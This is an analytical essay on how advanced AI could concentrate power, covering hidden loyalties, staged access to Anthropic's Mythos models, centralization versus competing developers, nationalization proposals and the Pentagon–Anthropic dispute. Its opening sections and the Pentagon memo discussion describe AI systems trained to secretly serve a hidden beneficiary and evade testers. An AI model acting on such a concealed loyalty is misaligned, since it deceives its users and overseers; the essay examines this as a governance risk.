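An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while secretly advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though an official, another employee or a foreign government could also be responsible. Such a system could be more dangerous than a single human spy because every copy would share the same loyalty.

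An AI system with a hidden loyalty would have to conceal it from skilled testers and still act on it effectively when needed. It could support a coup only if the government or armed forces also used it widely. In 2025 Forethought judged that the deception people could train into models was still basic and easy to discover. It also thought that nobody could easily add a hidden loyalty to a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Adding one unnoticed becomes easier as AI takes over more of the development work.

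Forethought cites experimental models that hid their goals but no example from a system in ordinary use. The lack of such an example is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden loyalty would leave no public evidence.

It is hard to tell how close the models of 2026 come to meeting this requirement, partly because outside evaluators depend on developers for access. In *Model access for third parties*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one evaluator wrote that having only the safeguarded public version of an Anthropic model would make it much harder to measure the model's ability to do AI research. If a developer refused fuller access, the evaluator would probably wait until the model's release to complain publicly.

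### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Those people could use the systems to plan strategy, spread propaganda or design weapons, so exclusive access could be dangerous even if the army and civil service used no AI. The danger depends on a large lead in capability, because courts, opposition parties and rival companies could defend themselves if they had equally good AI.

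Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matched human workers. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, which is far from certain.

Access to models with few safeguards could also narrow within a company. Many employees at AI developers have this access, partly because they need it for their research. If AI took over the research, senior executives might be the only people who still had access. An executive could also demand an exemption from monitoring by claiming that monitoring slowed their work, and a head of state could demand one by citing national security.

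AI in 2026 comes closer to meeting this requirement than the requirements for loyal workforces or hidden loyalties. The leading developers are within months of one another, so none has the kind of lead that Forethought fears. But they have begun to reserve some dangerous capabilities for selected users, most prominently Anthropic with its Mythos models.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old.

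Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders early access. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

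A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for everyone with safeguards against hacking and dangerous uses of biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The newest versions of Fable and Mythos, from November, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and organizations have to apply to use it. OpenAI similarly offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to "trusted" users, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026).

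Supporters of staged access can point to benefits for defenders. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws as soon as defenders did. But the head start is only useful if someone fixes the flaws in time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the people who repair software often can't keep up with the reports they already receive.

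Critics see staged access as a privilege for a few. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that staged access makes AI governance a question of who gets early access and time to prepare, and who deals with the consequences later. The Stimson Center fears that staged access will concentrate control over AI in a few companies and US agencies. Several launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or announced plans to do so. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, but it chose the first partners itself.

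Both readings are partly right. Glasswing reached about 200 organizations, including a direct competitor, which is very different from one leader having sole control of powerful AI. But it let a private company decide who got a strategically important capability first. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos, but worries that less responsible companies will use it as a precedent.

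Anthropic also made the public version, Fable 5, switch to a weaker model without telling the user when it detected that someone might be using its answers to train a competing model. Researchers objected, and on June 11 Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. The switch was a commercial and security safeguard, not a hidden loyalty, but it shows that a developer can make a model treat some users differently without their knowledge.

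The US government then took over deciding who could use the models. On June 12, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government restored Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then let Anthropic restore general access to Fable a few days later.

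A government that controls access to frontier AI can stop a reckless company, but a president could also use that control to reserve the best AI for supporters. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes growing interest within the US government in making staged access a general rule. If that happens, the choice of who gets early access will increasingly be political.

### How a company could overpower a state

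Cotra argues that a leading AI company could become more powerful than national governments, even if its AI did exactly what the company wanted. She expects governments to need AI to protect people from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's systems were vastly better than all others, the police and the military might have to rely on those systems even for protection against that company.

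The company could then train its AI to obey its chief executive instead of the government. Cotra compares the result to a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage, which Cotra considers plausible. It also depends on the government letting the company stay independent while its lead grows. In the weapons scenario, the company would also have to turn designs into working weapons before anyone stopped it.

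In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its most powerful models worldwide because of a government order, a month after investors had valued the company at $965 billion. This is evidence against the assumption that the government would not intervene. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization was much more likely, with the president's administration controlling model releases and much of what the AI was trained to value. That would prevent a company from dominating the state, but it could give a ruler the same power.

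The standoff does not refute Cotra's scenario, because the company in it would have far more powerful AI than Anthropic had. But every company would first have to pass through a stage when the government could still shut it down. Her scenario is most plausible if that stage is short or if the company can hide its progress.

### Comparison with the German mechanisms

Crane identified five ways concentrated industry helped Hitler consolidate power. Four of them could plausibly apply to AI, but the fifth, control through cartels, is a poor fit.

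Like the German monopolies, whose profits the regime could protect or take away, AI developers have much to lose from government hostility. Bove notes that such hostility could have disrupted Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, and that the government might turn off the company's models again. After the standoff, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. That is a reasonable security measure, not support for a ruler, and the company had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But a president could use the same pressure to demand political favors, and a developer could offer much more than the donations Hitler received, such as help with surveillance or propaganda.

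The Nazi regime relied on large companies to administer its policies because it had too few administrators. AI software could do this administrative work. IG Farben's managers depended on thousands of employees, any of whom might have objected, whereas a government with capable AI could run an agency with very few people. Relying on companies for administration could therefore strengthen a regime considerably more with AI than it did in Germany.

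Governments can use national champions to withhold technology from foreigners. The Nazi regime had IG Farben withhold know-how about synthetic rubber from American companies, and in June 2026 the US government temporarily denied foreigners access to Anthropic's best models. The Stimson Center writes that this showed how easily the United States could cut off countries that depend on American AI. As in Germany, power over foreigners does not necessarily help a leader gain power at home. However, Forethought warns that if AI gave one country an overwhelming lead, anyone who staged a coup there might also gain control of the rest of the world.

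German companies lost their internal checks mostly after Hitler had consolidated power. An AI company could lose its checks before anyone consolidates power, and for ordinary business reasons. If AI replaces most of the company's researchers, fewer people will know what its best models can do or be in a position to report misuse.

The Nazis used cartels to control industries with scores of separate firms. A ruler who wants to control frontier AI would have to deal with only a handful of developers, so an existing cartel would be less useful. There is also no evidence that these developers have agreed on prices or output. The closest parallel is Anthropic's plan to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for rating weaknesses in models' safeguards. A government could conceivably use such a group to pass on other instructions, but the standards themselves would not restrict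 competition.

Crane notes that modern antitrust law would forbid most of the conduct that concentrated German industry. But a developer that pulled far ahead by automating its own research would not need a merger or a cartel, and might not break any antitrust law.

Some of the AI risks have no real equivalent in Nazi Germany. Krupp could fire workers who refused to give the Nazi salute, but it had to replace them with other people. German industrialists armed the state but had no forces of their own that could defeat it. The German mechanisms helped Hitler get people's cooperation faster, while advanced AI could let a ruler do without most of it.

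### Objections to the scenarios

These scenarios assume capabilities that no deployed system has. Forethought wrote in 2025 that all three risk factors depended on much more advanced AI. Hacking has since come closest to the level it described, as Mythos shows, but Mythos could not give anyone control of a robot army because no such army exists. At the current rate of progress, the missing capabilities are a stronger argument that there is still time to prepare than that the danger will never arise.

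Physical force still requires people and factories. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but it acknowledges that the robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. A company that tried to build an army would need materials, electricity and chips from suppliers, who might notice what it was doing.

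Forethought replies that a small force may be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops did not intervene. This is a good answer where the military already has autonomous weapons that a plotter could take over, but it is less convincing for a company that would have to build its weapons first.

Institutions may adapt before AI becomes this powerful. Forethought expects strong pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, and expects methods of detecting hidden loyalties to improve. A system that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a soldier, who can be frightened into obeying. But leaders could insist on weaker rules during a war or other emergency. Hitler obtained the Enabling Act less than two months after taking office, so safeguards that take years to develop would have to be in place before such a leader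 came to power.

Rivals can also respond. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by 6 to 9 months, and concludes that an open equivalent of Mythos will exist within a year. At the pace of progress in 2026, a lead that short leaves little time to turn it into lasting political power, though it might be enough if AI research accelerated sharply. Competition also offers little protection against loyal AI within the government, because a president who had filled the ministries with obedient systems would still control them if another company sold a better model.

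## One developer, a few or many

One company with a large lead is dangerous partly because nobody else can match its AI, so several developers with similar models seem like a safeguard. But some researchers and politicians want fewer developers. The most far-reaching plans call for a centralized project, with one organization doing all frontier AI training for a country or alliance. Supporters hope that such a project would be more careful and harder to steal from. Critics fear that a ruler would need to capture only one organization.

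Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) compares having one project with having several. "Western" here mostly means American. Centralizing would mean either merging the existing developers or closing all but the leader, and both would require the US government's help.

### Racing and theft

Developers with close rivals have a reason to neglect safety to keep up. A single Western project would reduce this pressure, but Forethought expects the difference to be smaller than it first seems, because teams within one project can also compete and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Rivalry also does some good by giving companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

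How a single project would affect the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing it, so pooling American computing power might reduce racing by putting the United States further ahead. But China could respond by pooling its own resources, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

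Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's trained parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to break into and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defenses were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a big enough project could be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones. Forethought concludes that centralization would protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources and a strong motive to steal them.

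### Access and the government's attention

Competing developers have to sell good products soon and cheaply, or they will lose customers. A single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing any business. Forethought thinks this would leave the rest of the world much weaker relative to the project, and would make a coup easier by giving a small group exclusive access to the most capable AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty in the project's models, and the project would have no competitor with a commercial reason to expose one.

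Forethought adds that the government's attention is limited, since "there's only one President." It expects every frontier developer to work closely with the US government. With fewer projects, officials could spend more time on each, so the government and the developers would become more entangled. A single project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other.

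This is plausible, but the Nazi regime used cartels to control industries with scores of firms, without needing a close relationship with each one. A modern government could likewise give one agency power over every AI developer. The argument is also weaker when there are only a few developers, because a president who might not have time to deal with thirty chief executives could easily deal with three.

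### A tentative case against centralization

Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that centralization would be good. Its best guess is that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because of the danger from concentrated power. A single project could have rules that limited its ties to the government or required it to sell access to others. But those rules would be a matter of policy, whereas a company in a competitive market must win customers to survive. Forethought has not seen a convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it had become extremely powerful.

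Forethought disagrees with people who think rising training costs make centralization inevitable. It argues that these costs point to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If training a frontier model costs $100 billion and the whole market brings in $250 billion, two developers that split the market equally would earn $125 billion each and cover their training costs. With three, each would earn about $83 billion, which is less than the cost of training.

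A developer that automates its research might also pull so far ahead that nobody could compete. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. That would let the leader keep an advantage but limit its size. Outside inspectors could also watch how the leader trained and used its models.

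Forethought says its best guess could be wrong if governments can't protect more than one project from theft, if they can't write rules that stop companies from racing, or if China lacks the computing power to respond. It also thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements, so it would rather improve both than campaign for either.

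### The case for fewer projects

Critics who favor centralization tend to worry more about losing control of AI than about who controls it. In the forum discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, one reader compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous balls. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The reader thinks one dangerous system could do more harm than a safe one could prevent, because attacking people is easier than protecting them. The best policy would then be to draw as rarely as possible and use any safe system for safety research before drawing again.

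One of the post's co-authors answered that a single responsible developer might be enough to make the whole field safer. That developer could find a reliable way to keep AI under control and share it, or could produce strong evidence that ordinary training methods create systems that seek power. Other developers would then have no excuse for ignoring the problem. The co-author thought this was the better description of the next few years, but that it could stop being true once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

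The reader agreed that a shared solution would probably make a real difference, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. The reader also hadn't seen companies compete on safety in the way Forethought hoped.

They also disagreed about what counts as centralization. The reader included strict regulation, since one body would decide who could train which models. The author meant only a single project that does all pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The distinction matters for authoritarian capture because a regulator that can block training has no powerful model of its own to use against the opposition. A ruler who controlled the regulator could still use it to punish developers that refused to cooperate.

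Theft raises a similar problem, because a thief only has to break into the least secure developer. If each of three equally capable developers has a 5 percent chance of losing its best model in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets stolen is about 14 percent. A single project would be safer if it could keep its own risk below 14 percent, which might be difficult if it attracted more determined attackers.

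Much of the disagreement is about which disaster seems more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent could agree with them about the danger of dictatorship and still prefer one project, if they believed a single project would take fewer risks.

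### How many developers would have to cooperate

Suppose, as an illustration, that a ruler makes an unlawful demand of every frontier developer, and each refuses with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. With n developers, the ruler's chance of success is 1 − 0.8ⁿ if one willing developer is enough, and 0.2ⁿ if all of them must agree.

| Developers | Ruler needs one | Ruler needs all |
|---|---|---|
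| One | 20% | 20% |
| Three, independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Five, independent | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three, acting alike half the time | 34% | 10% |

A ruler might need only one willing developer to build a system that monitors opponents or replaces civil servants who would have objected. Having more developers then helps the ruler, who can keep asking until one agrees. But a ruler who wants to keep courts, journalists and rival parties from using equally good AI needs every developer near the frontier to cooperate, so each additional developer is a serious obstacle.

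In the last row, the developers no longer always decide independently. Half the time all three give the same answer, which has a 20 percent chance of being yes. The rest of the time they decide separately. The ruler's chance of finding at least one willing developer is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 48.8, or about 34 percent, and the chance of getting all three is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 10 percent. Adding more developers could not bring the chance of getting all of them below 10 percent, because half the time they would still act like a single company.

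Developers could act alike, for example because they are subject to the same laws or because several rent computing power from the same companies. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could not have won his dispute with its board without Microsoft's support. If suppliers have that much influence, a ruler might sway several developers at once by pressuring one supplier.

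Competition could also make each developer more willing to comply. The leaders of an AI company might worry, as German executives did in the 1930s, that a more cooperative rival would take any contract they turned down. Suppose this lowered each developer's chance of refusing from 80 to 70 percent, and each decided independently. A ruler who needed only one of three developers would then succeed 66 percent of the time instead of 49. A ruler who needed all three would still have only a 3 percent chance. Each developer's chance of refusing would have to fall to about 42 percent before controlling all three was as easy as controlling a single developer with an 80 percent chance of refusing.

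The effect of having more or fewer developers therefore depends on what the ruler needs and on how independent the developers are. The number of companies doesn't measure either, and a plan can change how independent the companies are without changing how many there are.

### Public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few oligarchs should not control it. Some readers mistook his October column for a bailout proposal, so he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, in which the public must prevail over the owners, and he is right that voters have very little say in what these companies build.

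His preferred tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct civilian industry for national security. He explained how this might work in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in his newsletter, Forever Wars, in late 2025. The government could make itself a priority customer, set contract prices so low that they nearly amount to confiscation, and take over companies that need rescuing.

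Ackerman concedes that the law may not allow outright nationalization. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the steel industry, and in 1953 Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman suggests restoring that power. He also suggests that threatening to add justices might persuade the Court to abandon the 1952 ruling.

These suggestions are a serious weakness in a plan meant to protect democracy. They would take AI from unaccountable owners by removing two limits on what a president can seize. Ackerman wants socialists to use these powers, but any later president would have them too.

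In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the companies if they fail financially. They would turn the companies' research into national laboratories under congressional oversight, and run their computing like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on fees. With research and computing split, a ruler would have to control more than one organization. But a reader of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use such laboratories for "authoritarian control."

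Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. A public laboratory that operates alongside private companies adds a developer, whereas nationalizing all the companies could remove the last independent developers.

A third group would let the companies stay private but give the public a share. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, which they would pay in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump was also open to partial government ownership. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

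The objections come from the left as well as the right. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and argues that public ownership would not change this. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which Schneier published on his blog, warns that a government with a stake in the companies' profits would have a reason to remove regulation.

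Public stakes could also make the companies less independent of each other. If one fund owned half of every leading developer and its shares carried votes, whoever appointed the fund's managers could influence all the companies at once, even though the number of companies and their market shares would stay the same. The danger would be smaller if the shares had no votes, or if no single official could replace the managers.

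### Private competition

Adam Thierer rejects all of these plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. In his view, both replace market competition to build better products with political decisions about which companies and technologies to support. He would address the risks of AI with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

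Thierer's political argument is more relevant to authoritarian capture. He argues that under centralized control, companies would try to please politicians to keep their protection or contracts. His essay for the R Street Institute cites reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that find politically motivated interference in state-owned companies. Italy's state holding company, which the parties used for patronage, is a good example, though patronage can fall well short of dictatorship.

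Instead of centralized control, Thierer favors thousands of entrepreneurs pursuing different ideas. That describes businesses that build products with AI much better than frontier training, which only a handful of companies can afford. Leaving the frontier to the market would therefore preserve only a few developers, and a government can pressure private companies without owning them. His argument is strongest as a warning against giving the government new ways to reward and punish companies.

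The AI Now Institute observes that promoting national monopolies has not necessarily kept countries competitive in earlier technological transformations. It also rejects comparisons between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, because it sees them as a way for AI companies to make limits on their power look unpatriotic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AI development in one or more companies but encouraging investors from many countries to buy shares. He would also strengthen corporate governance and have governments set rules for responsible development. He hopes this would be more practical than a new international organization and would reduce the risk that a government expropriates the companies. *Open Global Investment*, which discusses criticisms of his plan, notes that the plan assumes governments will not nationalize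 the companies.

Spreading ownership widely gives profits to more people, but it probably would not protect a company against a ruler. IG Farben and Nissan were both widely owned, and both served authoritarian regimes. Foreign shareholders might complain more effectively with their own governments' support, but they would not control the company's buildings or staff.

### Open research

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues for a research commons that would bring together universities, companies and public funders. It would give scientists access to frontier-scale computing and advanced models without joining a private laboratory. He compares this with the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without asking a dominant company for permission.

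Konwinski shares the worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but thinks secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. He objects to Fable 5's hidden switch to a weaker model because Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, and hopes this would push researchers toward new methods. The commons would therefore probably not give the public a model as good as the best private one. Its main value as a check would be to create a larger group of independent experts who could test models and recognize misuse. These experts would help against hidden loyalties, but less against a president who openly ordered developers to cut off the opposition.

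Open research also conflicts with security. If the commons published the parameters of a dangerous model, anyone could get them without stealing them. Konwinski does not call for unconditional openness, so someone would still need to decide which results the commons should withhold.

### A national or international project

Altman has said that it might be better for AGI to be built as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The strongest reasons for a national project are that it could stop companies from racing each other and protect their models with military-grade security. But it would also put the country's best AI within reach of its head of government. An international project is meant to keep some of these benefits while giving other countries a way to object.

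The philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favors an international project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks it would constrain any one country more than an American project would, and leave more time to manage dangers than private competition would. But he acknowledges that it might be slow and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

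His plan would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and when to deploy them, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members.

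A country could get around the voting rules by seizing the computers, and half of the project's data centers would be in the United States. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centers down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

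This would give several parties in a single project the power to refuse independently, a possibility that the simple choice between one developer and many leaves out. An American president would need the cooperation of at least five other governments to use the models lawfully. The protection would fail if the president could disable the switches or copy a model while it was running, and there would be no competing Western model to fall back on.

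MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and that its share could never fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreement. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so European members could not block them forever.

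Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, and members made most early decisions unanimously. Agreements that took effect in 1973 spread power further by capping the American vote at 40 percent. Competing systems later grew, and members privatized Intelsat in 2001. This history is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But telephone satellites could not replace an army, so it is much weaker evidence that the country would respect the arrangement if breaking it offered overwhelming power.

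### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought also suggests separating training from sales. One project would do the pre-training and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models near the frontier. The companies would adapt these models for particular uses and compete to sell them. A stricter version would bar the project from doing anything else and would license more than five sellers.

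This licensing arrangement is meant to combine the safety benefits of a single project with the access that competition provides. No Western rival would rush to train a bigger model, and customers could choose among sellers. If the limits held, the project could not charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on political lobbying.

However, the sellers would be much less independent than they looked, because they would all rely on the same trainer. A ruler who captured the trainer could cut off every seller, denying advanced AI to everyone else, or give them worse models than the government used. A hidden loyalty added during training might also survive in every seller's version. If the ruler needed one willing seller, having five would make it easier to find one.

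The sellers could be more independent if they kept their own copies of the models, as users of open-weight models already do, and inspected them for hidden loyalties. The law could also require the trainer to give every licensed seller the same version at the same time, and courts could enforce the rule. If the trainer cut them off, the sellers would still have limited time to find or build a replacement before their copies became outdated.

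## How governments and AI developers depend on each other

Having several frontier AI developers protects against authoritarian capture only if they can withstand the consequences of refusing a ruler's demands. American officials have at least seven ways to reward or punish a developer. Developers also have influence over the government, partly because its agencies already rely on their models. Much of this mutual dependence is normal, since a government has to buy software and investigate companies that may have broken the law. But a president could use the same powers against a company that refused to help weaken the courts, the press or the opposition.

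### The government's powers over developers

| Power | Who decides | Main law | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The agency that buys | Procurement laws | Losing bidders, before federal auditors or a court |
| Emergency production orders | The president and departments | Defense Production Act (1950) | The company, in court |
| Export controls | Mainly the Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The company, but courts can hear few claims |
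| Permits and energy | Mostly state and local bodies | Zoning, pollution and utility laws | Residents, electricity customers and the company |
| Equity stakes | Officials and the company's board | Depends on where the money comes from | Shareholders and Congress |
| Investigations | Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | The company, at the agency and then in court |
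| Security designations | The head of an agency | Two supply-chain laws | The supplier, in court |

Contracts alone give the government little power over the largest developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the company's annualized revenue in August 2026. The government has much more leverage when it can influence what its other suppliers buy.

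The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers. It is less clear whether officials could use it to demand a product the company doesn't make, such as a model retrained without its usual restrictions. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the department can direct otherwise. The act can also support oversight. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

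Companies have fewer ways to challenge export controls than most other agency actions, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Since the payment doesn't reduce any security risk the chips pose, the deal suggests that officials can easily use a security power to bargain for something else.

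Permits are harder for a president to use against a developer, because many state and local bodies decide where data centers can be built and how they get electricity. A president could still favor a company by offering it federal land or speeding up federal approvals.

The US government has also begun to take stakes in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel, paying mostly with grants that Congress had intended for chip factories, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had made a "golden share" in US Steel a condition of the company's sale. That share lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants, so it gives the government more control than its much larger stake in Intel. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials had preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal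 shares or profit-sharing. Any risk to these companies' independence would depend more on the government's voting and veto rights than on the size of its stake.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

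In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about the law, a promise to obey it would not rule out that surveillance.

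The Pentagon refused to accept any limits beyond those set by law. It argued that the elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to use the military's tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The California court noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

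Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Pentagon and rent computing power to Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban could have cut Anthropic off from most of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban.

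### Whether a supplier's control over its model is a security risk

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party." The government later focused more on updates, arguing that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a new version of Claude before delivering it.

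Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the model doesn't change by itself. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence to rebut Anthropic's account of its access.

The argument about updates is stronger than the argument about a remote shutdown because it concerns a kind of hidden loyalty, which testing might not reveal. But the same is true of any developer's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Anthropic had openly stated what it would not allow, which is weak evidence that it would commit secret sabotage.

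### The two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a wider range of information technology. Its broader language made it easier for the government to defend using it against an American supplier.

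On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled against the designation under the older law. She found that the law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, and that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Two days after finishing the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

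The procedure was flawed too. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating with the company. The record also didn't discuss any less drastic measures officials had considered. Lin's ruling also rejected the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

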